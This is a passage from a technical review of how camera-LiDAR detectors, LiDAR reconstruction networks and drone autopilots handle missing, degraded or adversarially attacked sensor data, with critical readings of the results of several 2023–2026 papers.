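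$$\max\big(\|\hat{x} - x\|,\ \|\hat{x} - x'\|\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

If two patients have the same input scan but different real target scans, a model that produces one output per input must be wrong about at least one of the targets, by at least half the difference between them. *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI* includes a case consistent with this. A patient's real scan after the contrast injection had dark areas inside the tumour, which suggested dead tissue. These areas were not clearly visible before the injection, and the synthetic scan left them out.

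## Missing camera or LiDAR features filled in by self-driving detectors

A self-driving car can lose a sensor for a fraction of a second, or receive degraded data from a sensor in fog, and it still has to detect everything around it. Several recent detectors try to fill in the missing information using data from the other sensor, from the same sensor a moment earlier, or from whatever the impaired sensor still delivers.

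### One map of the ground

Most current camera-LiDAR detectors build a *bird's-eye-view* map, a grid laid over the ground around the car in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing what is there. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023) uses 200 by 200 cells with 256 numbers in each. One network fills a grid from the camera images and another does the same from the LiDAR points. Both grids cover the same ground, so the detector can merge them cell by cell, and a final network draws boxes around the objects.

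Filling the LiDAR grid is simple because every point has a measured distance, whereas a camera pixel gives only a direction. An object twice as large and twice as far away covers the same pixels, so the camera network has to estimate distance from patterns learned in training. A common method predicts a probability for each possible distance and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in those proportions. If the network assigns 60% to 20 metres and 40% to 25 metres, the features go into both cells with those weights, which blurs the car along that line. LiDAR records no colour or texture and returns few points from distant objects that a camera may show clearly.

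The standard test is nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. Detectors are scored by mean average precision (mAP), which treats a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true one, using several distances between 0.5 and 4 metres. Wang and colleagues trained the camera and LiDAR halves of UniBEV separately, and they scored 36.9 and 57.8, compared with 64.2 for the full detector. Adding cameras to LiDAR therefore raises mAP by about 6 points, and adding LiDAR to cameras raises it by about 27.

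### When one grid goes blank

Many detectors merge the grids by concatenation, which places the two lists of numbers in each cell end to end. When a sensor is missing, zeros fill its part of the list. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on BEVFusion, a widely used detector of this type, in *SB-BEVFusion*. It scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.4 without the cameras and 1.1 without the LiDAR, although the camera images were clean and a camera-only detector can score more than 30 on them.

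Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, found that their baseline detectors scored 0.0 under complete LiDAR loss. They attribute this to training in which the model relies on the sensor with the better geometry and never learns to work without it. The detectors' existing camera pathway also uses LiDAR to place image features, so losing LiDAR damages the camera grid too. Their method, Grace-BEV, adds a second camera pathway that never uses LiDAR, trains it first, and then trains the whole detector with one sensor removed in half of the examples. This raised the score without LiDAR to 34.7 at best, roughly what a camera-only detector achieves. Grace-BEV does not predict the missing LiDAR features.

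### Repairing the data before fusion

*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffFusion, a five-step system that repairs the raw data before the detector builds its grids.

1. A diffusion model generates a clean camera image in ten steps, with the weather-damaged image as a guide.
2. A second network finds objects in the cleaned image and draws flat boxes around them.
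3. The system turns the LiDAR points into a *range image*, in which each pixel records the distance in one direction, and cuts out the patches inside the boxes.
4. A network adds new pixels between the existing ones in each patch, with more for objects that have few points.
5. The detector builds the two grids, corrects small misalignments between them and merges them.

In step 4, if $O$ is the patch after enlargement, $M$ a mask that marks the measured pixels and $U$ the network, the repaired patch is

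$$O' = M \odot O + (1-M) \odot U(O).$$

The image therefore determines only where to add points. The distances come from the LiDAR points that survived, so $U$ has no distance data for a car that returned no points. The mask also keeps every measured pixel. This suits weather that deletes points, but it leaves false points in place.

He and colleagues tested DiffFusion on KITTI with simulated rain, fog and strong sunlight, each at five severity levels. The table gives average precision for cars at moderate difficulty. The unrepaired detector is Focals Conv, which DiffFusion builds on, and PV-RCNN uses LiDAR only.

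| System | Clean | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired fusion detector | 85.9 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 |
| With data repair only | – | 59.2 | 69.9 | 81.5 |
| Full DiffFusion | 85.1 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| PV-RCNN, LiDAR only | 84.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |

The repair recovered a lot of the lost accuracy in rain and fog and lowered accuracy on clean data by less than a point. He and colleagues claim the best results in every kind of weather, but in their own figures for fog, PV-RCNN scores six points higher and another LiDAR-only detector 0.7 points higher. Fog damages both sensors in this test, so there is no clean stream, yet ignoring the images worked better than repairing them. The ablation turns on the image repair and the LiDAR repair together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The diffusion model also had an advantage because it had already been trained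 on weather-damaged driving scenes.

Ignoring the LiDAR and relying on the camera would have worked poorly. The best camera-only detector in the comparison scored 11.5 on clean KITTI data, partly because KITTI scores depend on how closely a predicted box overlaps the true one, so errors in distance lower them.

Scores were much lower in real fog. On 442 foggy scenes from DENSE, a dataset recorded in northern Europe, DiffFusion scored 31.9, the LiDAR-only detector SECOND scored 30.5, and the unrepaired fusion detector scored 4.3, all after training only on KITTI. PV-RCNN, the best in simulated fog, scored 13.8. He and colleagues give no clear-weather scores for DENSE, so some of the drop may be due to the different car and sensors. DiffFusion beat the best LiDAR-only detector by 1.4 points, but its repairs and new fusion step slowed the detector from 6.2 to 4.3 frames per second on a high-end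 graphics card.

### Predicting features from past frames

*BEVFusion* (2022), one of two detectors with that name, can't identify an object that neither sensor captures, as its developers point out. Any detector that uses data from only a single moment has this limit. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) gets around it by storing each sensor's features from the last six frames. The module attaches to a trained detector without changing its weights.

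When a sensor drops out at time $t$, a transformer reads the stored frames and predicts how the features have changed since the previous frame:

$$\hat F_t = F_{t-1} + \tilde F_t .$$

Training penalises the squared distance between $\hat F_t$ and the real features, which are available because the training recordings are complete. A small network then estimates the uncertainty of the prediction at each location, as a variance $\sigma^2$, by minimising

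$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\|\hat F - F\|^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2\right).$$

A large $\sigma^2$ reduces the penalty for a bad prediction but increases the logarithmic term, and the total is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the actual squared error. Finally, the camera and LiDAR grids exchange information, with less weight on uncertain locations.

LiDAR features predicted from earlier scans aren't subject to the limit on what can be predicted from the clean stream, because they contain real, slightly outdated distance measurements.

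Li and colleagues deleted each sensor's data at random in each frame, independently of the other sensor. The table shows mAP on nuScenes before and after adding ModalPatch to four detectors.

| Detector | Nothing missing | 10% missing | 30% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 → 63.4 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
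| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 → 68.0 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 → 68.7 | 45.4 → 59.0 | 27.9 → 44.1 |

With half of the data missing, a quarter of frames have both sensors, a quarter only LiDAR, a quarter only cameras and a quarter neither. UniBEV scores 64.2, 58.2, 35.0 and 0 in these cases, an average of about 39. Precision doesn't average exactly like that, but 46.3 is well above 39, so the memory seems to supply information that the current frame lacks.

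Most of the gain comes from the memory, and the uncertainty weights add about a point. With half of the data missing, the memory raised UniBEV's score from 35.5 to 42.0. Exchanging information between the sensors raised it to 44.9, and the uncertainty weights raised it to 46.3. The same steps raised CMT's score from 27.2 to 40.5, 43.2 and then 44.2.

ModalPatch can't help a detector that never learned to use one of its sensors. CMT scored 0.3 with cameras only, even when no frame was missing, and adding the module did not change that. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They don't compare the module with reusing the previous frame's features or carrying the previous boxes forward, so it is hard to tell how much the transformer is needed.

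The test also favours short outages. Even when half of the data is missing, the chance that one sensor was absent for all six previous frames is 1 in 64. But six frames after a sensor died, its memory would contain only the module's own predictions. The memory also stores whatever arrives from a sensor that is present, so false points that an attacker injected before the system noticed would stay there and could shape the replacement.

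Missing features can also be rebuilt from neighbouring sensors of the same kind. *RMP* (2025) does this for a missing camera, using the cameras on either side, whose images overlap with its own at the edges. By default, it copies their features into the left and right fifths of the missing view and fills the middle three fifths with a learned placeholder, then uses a transformer to predict the whole view. On nuScenes, where the task was to label every LiDAR point by object type, the score fell by only 3.2 points, to 80.8, with all six cameras missing and no neighbouring views to predict from. LiDAR seems nearly sufficient for this task on its own, and training with missing views probably helped more than the prediction did.

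### Separating what the sensors share

Image and LiDAR features both contain a car's position, size and category. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) try to separate this shared information from what only one sensor supplies, so that if one sensor is damaged, the other still has a usable copy of the shared information.

A common encoder processes both grids and produces shared features $F_{ic}$ from the camera and $F_{il}$ from the LiDAR. Separate encoders produce the features specific to each sensor, $F_{sc}$ and $F_{sl}$. Training minimises two quantities,

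$$L_{\text{sim}} \propto \|F_{ic} - F_{il}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{diff}} \propto F_{ic}^{\top} F_{sc} + F_{il}^{\top} F_{sl},$$

where the first makes the two shared versions agree and the second is meant to keep the specific features from repeating them. A network can satisfy both by outputting zeros everywhere, and with these two losses alone the detector became less robust than the plain one. Ding and colleagues prevent this by making the shared features detect objects by themselves during training.

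The system then recombines the parts. Each sensor's specific features draw on the other sensor's shared features and grid. Three small networks called experts process the improved features, one for the camera, one for LiDAR and one for both together. A router assigns the experts weights that add up to one, and the detector uses the weighted sum of their outputs. The weights act as a soft switch between the experts, and the system does not replace a missing stream.

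Ding and colleagues trained on clean nuScenes data and tested on simulated damage that the model had never seen. The scores are mAP.

| Damage | BEVFusion | Decouple and recouple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| LiDAR with 4 of 32 beams | 47.3 | 55.3 |
| LiDAR with 1 of 32 beams | 11.3 | 22.8 |
| LiDAR covering 90° of 360° | 16.4 | 24.6 |
| One of six cameras missing | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| Heavy fog, LiDAR only | 63.3 | 65.6 |
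| Heavy fog, cameras only | 65.9 | 68.4 |
| Heavy fog, both | 58.9 | 63.9 |
| Heavy motion blur, both | 50.8 | 52.8 |

The method beat BEVFusion in every row, but its largest gains came in rows where neither model did well. With one LiDAR beam and all six cameras intact, it scored 22.8, while camera-only detectors scored between 28 and 41 in Wang and colleagues' tests on the same validation scenes. The comparison is rough because the image networks differ, but the damaged LiDAR still seems to pull the result below what the cameras could achieve alone.

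Training on damaged scans raised scores more than changing the architecture did. When the training data included LiDAR scans with a limited field of view, BEVFusion's score at 120° of coverage rose from about 22 to 41.5, and the new design's rose from 29.6 to 45.2. Defenders usually won't have examples of an attack to train on in advance, so the scores for unseen damage are probably the better guide to security.

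### Detectors that reconstruct nothing

Averaging the two grids avoids the problem with zeros. When one sensor is missing, the average is the other sensor's grid, in the format that the rest of the detector expects. UniBEV uses a weighted average, with a learned weight for each of the 256 numbers. SB-BEVFusion uses a plain average and trains a single shared network on a shuffled mixture of examples with both sensors, LiDAR alone and cameras alone.

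| mAP on nuScenes | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| UniBEV's halves trained separately | – | 57.8 | 36.9 |

Essl and colleagues took UniBEV's scores from a version trained without data augmentation, which probably explains its lower score with both sensors. Allowing for this, UniBEV scores at most two points below networks trained for one sensor, so simple averaging with incomplete training data nearly reaches the clean-streams-only baseline. For SB-BEVFusion, losing the cameras lowers the score by 2.9 points, and even a perfect camera reconstruction could recover no more than that. The room for improvement is in reconstructing LiDAR, where the gap is about 30 points or more.

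Yang's (2026) master's thesis, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, directly tested whether predicted LiDAR features can close that gap. Yang trained a network to predict UniBEV's LiDAR grid from its camera grid, then gave the predicted grid and the real camera grid to the unchanged detector. This follows the decide, predict and feed procedure but omits the decide step. The detector scored 35.2, compared with 35.0 with the cameras alone and 64.2 with the real LiDAR.

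Errors in distance explain most of this. Yang compared the predicted LiDAR features with the real ones on four types of object. When a detection counted as correct within four metres of the true position, predicted features scored 70.1 and real ones 79.2. Within half a metre, the scores were 11.2 and 63.3. The camera grid contains streaks along the line of sight where the distance is uncertain, and the reconstructor could not determine where on a streak the object was. Yang used a single network design with a squared-error loss. A better reconstructor might score somewhat higher, but its input would contain the same streaks.

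Damaged LiDAR was more useful than predicted LiDAR. With 8 beams instead of 32, UniBEV with both sensors still scored 39.1. Discarding these scans and substituting predicted features would have lowered that score by about four points. Yang also retrained the LiDAR encoder for the 8-beam scans without human labels. Using the predicted features as the target lowered the fusion score to 36.8, while using boxes detected from the camera images raised it to 43.1.

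### Damage without an attacker

DiffFusion's tests cover weather, ModalPatch's cover missing frames, and Ding and colleagues' cover weather, sensor settings and faults. None of the three papers tests a deliberate attack. Ding and colleagues do test crosstalk, or interference between LiDAR units, but that interference isn't designed to mislead the detector. Crosstalk lowered BEVFusion's score by about ten points, far less than losing most of the beams did.

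Even the random tests can be hard to interpret. Under the heaviest level of what Essl and colleagues label camera fog, SB-BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in size, direction and speed, fell from 69.7 to 35.7. The same model scored 69.6 without cameras, so if the fog affected only the images, switching the cameras off would have almost doubled the score. But in Ding and colleagues' tests, heavy camera fog lowered BEVFusion's score on the same scale by only 1.5 points, so the fog in Essl and colleagues' benchmark may have damaged the LiDAR data as well.

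The components that control how much these systems rely on each sensor have been exposed only to ordinary damage, not to deliberate attacks. Grace-BEV's router uses the average and maximum of the LiDAR features to set how much the system relies on LiDAR guidance, and Zhang and colleagues note that its output is not a calibrated estimate of the sensor's reliability. Missing points should change those statistics noticeably, but a few well-placed false points might not, and an injection attack needs only one car-shaped cluster.

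## LiDAR point clouds reconstructed under gradient attack

None of those detectors faced deliberately altered LiDAR data. In *TriFusion-AE*, Neogi (2025) tested such alterations on a network that repairs a LiDAR scan using depth estimated from the cameras and a written description of the scene. At large attack budgets, the three-input network had a much lower error than one that used only LiDAR. Some of that advantage comes from weak attacks, and some may come from the network hardly using the LiDAR.

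### From three inputs to one point cloud

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input into a small code and rebuilds the input from that code. The compression is meant to remove noise. Neogi's baseline is an autoencoder that takes only LiDAR data as input. Each LiDAR point has four numbers, three for position and one for reflection strength, which the encoder compresses into a single channel. TriFusion-AE keeps the same encoder and decoder and adds two inputs between them.

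1. A small network estimates a depth map from each camera image.
2. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, turns the text into 512 numbers.
3. The system cuts the LiDAR code, the depth maps and the text code into patches and represents each patch by 256 numbers.
4. *Cross-attention* merges the three, and the decoder turns the result back into a point cloud.

In the cross-attention step, each LiDAR patch supplies a query $Q_L$, and each depth or text patch supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$. The merged features are

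$$z_L^* = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{Q_L K_D^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)V_D + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{Q_L K_T^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)V_T,$$

where $D$ stands for depth, $T$ for text, and $d = 256$. The softmax turns the match between a query and all the keys into weights that add up to one. Each LiDAR patch therefore receives a weighted average of the depth values and a weighted average of the text values, in equal parts.

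Neogi trained both networks on nuScenes-mini, a small subset of nuScenes, to simulate having little data. The training included no attacked scans. Neogi doesn't explain who or what would write the scene description in a moving car.

### One gradient step and forty small ones

For every number in the scan, the gradient of the error gives the direction, up or down, that makes the reconstruction worse. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) moves every number by the full budget in its bad direction, in one step:

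$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the mean squared error between the rebuilt scan and the clean one. The gradient describes the error only near the starting point, so a long step can overshoot. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and takes many steps of size $\eta$, recomputing the gradient each time:

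$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^{(t)}} \mathcal{L})\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value outside the perturbation budget back to the budget's boundary. Both attacks assume the attacker can compute gradients, which usually requires a copy of the model.

Neogi's LiDAR values range from −255 to 255, and the attack budgets from 0.1 to 70. The table gives the mean squared error of the rebuilt scan.

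| Budget | FGSM, LiDAR only | FGSM, three inputs | PGD, LiDAR only | PGD, three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 154.56 | 204.75 | 155.01 | 204.74 |
| 0.5 | 156.18 | 204.43 | 155.03 | 204.84 |
| 1 | 153.79 | 204.90 | 154.64 | 204.75 |
| 5 | 163.38 | 204.41 | 158.70 | 204.96 |
| 10 | 379.05 | 206.90 | 171.76 | 205.72 |
| 20 | 276.11 | 219.74 | 213.14 | 207.94 |
| 40 | 271.59 | 227.40 | 345.94 | 220.49 |
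| 55 | 985.44 | 283.27 | 490.86 | 233.89 |
| 60 | 3710.26 | 279.12 | 548.73 | 237.93 |
| 70 | 1095.94 | 278.32 | 659.05 | 244.73 |

Under PGD, the network that takes LiDAR, camera and text inputs is 32% worse than the LiDAR-only network at a budget of 0.1 and 63% better at 70. It is worse at the smaller budgets and better only at the larger ones, although Neogi concludes that it consistently outperforms the LiDAR-only network.

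The paper leaves out the simplest baseline, which is to use the attacked scan without repairing it. FGSM moves each value by the budget $\epsilon$, so the attacked scan's mean squared error is about $\epsilon^2$, or 25 at a budget of 5 and 100 at a budget of 10. The PGD inputs are mostly random noise spread evenly across the budget, so their error is about $\epsilon^2/3$. The unrepaired scan therefore has a lower error than either network's output up to a budget of about 14 for FGSM and 25 for PGD. The networks do worse because they damage nearly intact scans. With almost no attack, the typical error per value is already 12 for the LiDAR-only network and 14 for the three-input one. These errors would be large for positions in metres, though the average also includes reflection strength, which has a different scale.

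### How much weight the LiDAR deserves

Neogi also gives a theoretical argument that the extra inputs must help. Let $x^*$ be the clean scan. The LiDAR reading is $x = x^* + n_L + a$, with random noise $n_L$ and an attack $a$. The camera and text together give an estimate $g = x^* + b + n_P$, with a bias $b$ and random noise $n_P$. A simple way to combine them is

$$\hat x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha) g,$$

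where $\alpha$ is the weight on the LiDAR. If the two errors are unrelated, the expected squared error is

$$E(\alpha) = \alpha^2 V_x + (1-\alpha)^2 V_P,$$

where $V_x$ is the expected squared error of the LiDAR, attack included, and $V_P$ is that of the other estimate. Setting the derivative $2\alpha V_x - 2(1-\alpha)V_P$ to zero gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{V_P}{V_x + V_P}, \qquad E(\alpha^*) = \frac{V_x V_P}{V_x + V_P}.$$

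The second expression is always smaller than $V_x$, so Neogi concludes that fusion always beats the LiDAR alone.

That conclusion holds only if the weight is right for the current value of $V_x$. Suppose $V_x = 1$ and $V_P = 4$ without an attack, and an attack then raises $V_x$ to 100.

| Situation | Weight on LiDAR | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, best weight | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attack, weight unchanged | 0.80 | 64.16 |
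| Attack, weight chosen again | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| Attack, LiDAR ignored | 0 | 4.00 |
| Attack, LiDAR alone | 1 | 100 |

If the system doesn't detect the attack, it keeps the weight at 0.8, and its error is 16 times what it would be without the LiDAR. Adjusting the weight after detecting the attack is hardly better than switching the LiDAR off, so almost all of the gain comes from the detection. Neogi writes that training finds the best weight, but training without attacks would find the best weight for $V_x = 1$.

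The formula also assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, which is reasonable for random noise but not for an attack. If the errors are $e_x = n_L + a$ and $e_P = b + n_P$, the expected squared error contains another term, $2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[e_x \cdot e_P]$. An attacker who knows that the camera estimate tends to place cars too far away can push the LiDAR points in the same direction. If both expected squared errors are 4, the formula gives equal weights and predicts a combined squared error of 2. But if the two errors are identical, the combined squared error is 4 whatever the weight.

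Neogi's own results contradict the "always", since the three-input network does worse at small budgets. This may be because the network doesn't compute $\hat x$ at all.

### Does the scan reach the output?

In the cross-attention formula, the LiDAR appears only in the query $Q_L$, which sets the weights on the depth and text values. Those values come entirely from the camera and the text. Networks of this kind often have a *skip connection*, which adds the query's features back to the result. The paper's equations don't include one, although the code might.

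Without a skip connection, the LiDAR's measured distances never enter the merged features directly. The network would behave roughly as if $\alpha = 0$, and its error would stay near $V_P$ however badly the attacker corrupts the LiDAR input. This is consistent with the table, where the three-input error under PGD stays within three points of 205 up to a budget of 20. It rises to only 245 at a budget of 70, perhaps because altered queries select different patches.

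The results for ordinary Gaussian noise tentatively support the same conclusion. With three inputs, the error is close to 205 plus the variance of the noise: 303 at a standard deviation of 10, 1,087 at 30 and 3,762 at 60. This would happen if the output barely responded to the noise and the code compared the output with the noisy scan instead of the clean one. If so, the noise and attack errors are on different scales and can't be compared.

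Neogi measures *sensitivity* as the slope of a line fitted to the error as the attack budget grows. Under PGD, the slope is 0.58 for the three-input network and 7.05 for the LiDAR-only one. But an output that ignores the LiDAR would also score well on this measure. For example, a network that returned the same average street scene for every input would have a slope of zero.

Giving the network a LiDAR scan from a different street would show whether it uses the LiDAR input. If the error stays near 205, the network is reconstructing the scan from the camera and text, and the fair baseline is the same network with the LiDAR input blanked out. Such a design still has some security value, because the attacker can only reweight features that come from other streams. But it gives up the precise distances that are the reason for having a LiDAR, and camera images are a poor source of those, as Yang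 found in an experiment with predicted LiDAR features.

### An attack much smaller than its budget

The PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.01, so the gradient could move each value by at most 0.4. At a budget of 70, the random start moved each value by 35 on average, and the gradient contributed about 1% of the change. The bottom rows of the PGD columns therefore reflect almost entirely the effect of random noise. Covering a distance of 70 in 40 steps would require steps 175 times larger. In the top row, where 0.4 is more than enough to reach the edge of the budget, the attack barely changed either network's error.

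Two patterns in the table confirm that the attacks fell short of the worst case. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, but FGSM did more damage to the LiDAR-only network at budgets of 10, 20, 55, 60 and 70. The FGSM error also fluctuates as the budget grows, and is 3,710 at a budget of 60 but 1,096 at 70. An attacker with a budget of 70 could use the change found at 60, so the true worst case at 70 is at least 3,710. Neogi correctly notes that a longer FGSM step isn't necessarily a stronger attack, so the FGSM figures are only lower bounds on the possible damage.

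It is also unclear which network supplied the gradients, because Neogi writes only that the attack targets "the autoencoder model". If that means the LiDAR-only network, the three-input network faced a replayed attack designed for a different model. An adaptive attack, discussed in the later section on cleaning images with text, would compute gradients through the whole three-input network.

Neogi left the camera and text inputs clean throughout, although Cheng and colleagues found that the camera is an easy target for an attacker with a printer. Neogi also ran no detector on the rebuilt scans, so it is unknown whether a car using them would detect more or fewer pedestrians. Mean squared error is a poor guide to this. Suppose a scan has 30,000 points, 20 of them on a distant pedestrian, and the network moves those 20 points ten metres back onto a wall. The pedestrian disappears, but the mean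 squared error rises by less than 0.02, compared with totals of 155 and above.

Neogi acknowledges that the networks and benchmarks are simple, that stronger attacks have not been tested, and that the shared bottleneck may lose information when one stream is badly damaged.

### What attackers do to a LiDAR

Even a well-run PGD test would be weak evidence about attacks on a real sensor. FGSM and PGD shift every number in the scan by a limited amount, which is not how a real attack would change it. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar et al., 2026) points out that such methods ignore how sparse LiDAR data is and how the sensor works. Most detectors also group the points into small blocks first, which often filters out small shifts to single points.

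An attacker with a laser can change a whole region of the point cloud at once. The hardware attacks described in *SLAMSpoof* (2025) can corrupt 99% of the points in a sector 83 degrees wide, about 7,000 points, or erase nearly all the points within 80 degrees. These attacks don't need gradients either. Zhang and colleagues, who built the ATLAS benchmark, stress that a spoofing attacker exploits the measurement itself and needs no access to the detector's design, weights or training data.

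Test suites have started to attack image-based and point-based LiDAR models differently. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) uses PGD only for segmentation models that read the scan as an image. For detectors that read points, it moves, removes or injects points, and defines the budget as the largest distance any point may move. By that definition, Neogi's largest budgets look too large for the changes to stay hidden. If the positions are in metres, a budget of 70 would let each point move up to 70 metres along every axis.

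Kim and Kaur (2024) found in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that LiDAR data is harder to attack than images, but that existing defences often fall short.

### The closest stronger tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have rebuilt LiDAR from another sensor and tested the result against a competent attack, though several have done part of this. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) uses images and text to harden point-cloud models against attack, on the grounds that a change designed to fool a 3D model often fails to fool an image model. But the images are depth pictures rendered from the same points, so an attacker who controls the points also controls the images.

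*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) repairs a detector's damaged camera and LiDAR features without retraining the detector. It measures detection accuracy, but only under ordinary corruption and sensor failure, not gradient attacks. Its closest test to an injection attack is crosstalk between LiDAR units, which cut one detector's mean average precision on nuScenes from 71.2 to 10.8. The repair raised it only to 16.3.

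The best evidence on rebuilding a LiDAR scan under a real attack comes from a method that uses no other modality. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato et al., 2026) presents a defense against *jamming*, in which an attacker floods the sensor with rapid laser pulses until the points are practically random. The point cloud then contains almost nothing to repair. A LiDAR first records the returning light over time, as a *waveform*, then normally keeps only the position of a strong peak. But the true reflection is often still in the waveform, underneath the stronger attack pulses.

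PULSAR-Net separates attack pulses from true reflections by comparing lasers that fire at the same moment. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same pulses reach all the receivers, while true reflections arrive at different times because the lasers hit different objects. The network labels each moment of each waveform as background, reflection or attack. The system then deletes the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak.

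Yoshida and colleagues trained the network only on simulated jamming, which they produced by converting ordinary scans back into waveforms and adding pulses. They tested it on a real LiDAR, developed with a manufacturer, while a jamming device was running. The table gives mean average precision in the attacked area for detectors not retrained on the rebuilt scans. The simulated rows assume 110 lasers firing at once, whereas the real sensor had 96.

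| Test | Detector | No attack | Jammed | Jammed and rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, nuScenes | PointPillars | 69.9 | 0.0 | 65.5 |
| Simulated, nuScenes | CenterPoint | 72.7 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Simulated, KITTI | PV-RCNN | 74.8 | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| Real, static scenes | CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Real, driving scenes | CenterPoint | – | 0.2 | 63.1 |

In the simulations, the rebuilt scans recovered most of the lost precision, but one detector still lost 4 points and another 19. Results on the real static scenes were slightly better than with no attack, which Yoshida and colleagues attribute to the extra information in the waveform. There were only four static scenes, so the difference could also be chance. The driving scenes can't be compared with unattacked ones because the team couldn't repeat the same drive exactly. With the best detector, the system recovered 92% of the vehicles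 that the jamming had erased in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes.

A simpler method, which subtracts the average of the simultaneous waveforms, recovered at most 46% of the points in simulation, compared with about 90% for the network on the same dataset. The network relies heavily on the lasers firing simultaneously. Its accuracy on nuScenes fell from about 86% to 68% when the simulated sensor fired one laser at a time. It also transferred unevenly between sensors. When trained on simulated KITTI data, it recovered only 59% of the points on nuScenes.

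PULSAR-Net can do more than a camera-based reconstructor because it reads the attacked sensor, whose signal still contains the true distances. The limit on predictions from the clean streams therefore doesn't apply to it. However, it needs a sensor that exposes its waveforms, and it still depends on the untrusted stream. The simulated attacks vary their pulse timing at random, but the main experiments include no attack designed to make its pulses look like real reflections.

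## Drone sensors replaced by software under physical attack

A quadrotor stays level by measuring its own rotation and correcting it. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, does this 400 times a second. False measurements can make the drone crash before its operator reacts, so replacement measurements must be available immediately, though they may only need to last until the drone can land. They usually come mainly from a model of how the vehicle responds to its commands, with some input from other sensors.

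### Sound and false satellite signals

A drone's autopilot compares the target state with the state its sensors measure and changes the rotor speeds to reduce the difference. Gyroscopes measure how fast the drone rotates, and accelerometers measure acceleration. A barometer gives altitude from air pressure, a magnetometer gives the heading, and GPS gives the position.

The gyroscopes on small drones contain tiny vibrating parts, and sound at their resonant frequency can make them report a rotation that isn't happening. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, simulated such an attack on a 3DR Solo, a commercial quadrotor, with a false roll reading of 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) per second. The autopilot tried to cancel the roll by rolling the drone the other way, fast enough to put a level drone on its side in about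 two seconds. The drone turned over and crashed.

Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, as Park and Yoo (2026) point out in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, so an attacker's transmitter can override the real ones. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false signal that makes a drone's altitude look too high, so the autopilot descends until the drone lands. The example is based on the loss of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, which Iran's government claims to have brought down in its territory with a cyberattack.

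The traditional protection is to carry several sensors of the same kind and average their readings or take a majority vote. The Solo has three gyroscopes, which should all read zero when it hovers level. If an attack makes one of them read 0.8 radians per second, the average is wrong at 0.27, but the majority vote is still zero. If two of them read 0.8, the average is 0.53 and the majority vote is 0.8. In Choi and colleagues' tests, voting failed once two or three gyroscopes were under attack.

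Gyroscopes of different models should resist a single sound better than identical ones, since each model has its own resonant frequency. But Choi and colleagues list the same gyroscope model twice among the Solo drone's sensors, so a single tone might affect a majority of its gyroscopes.

Combining different kinds of sensors gives a drone only limited protection. Most drones use an *extended Kalman filter*, which predicts the next state from a model of the vehicle and then corrects the prediction with each sensor's reading, including readings from sensors under attack. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki et al., 2024) cites a 2018 experiment in which sound and magnetic signals disturbed the gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetometer together and shifted the filter's estimate.

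### A model fitted to flight logs

Choi and colleagues replace each attacked sensor with a *software sensor*, a prediction of what the real one would report. The prediction starts from a state-space model,

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + D\,u(t).$$

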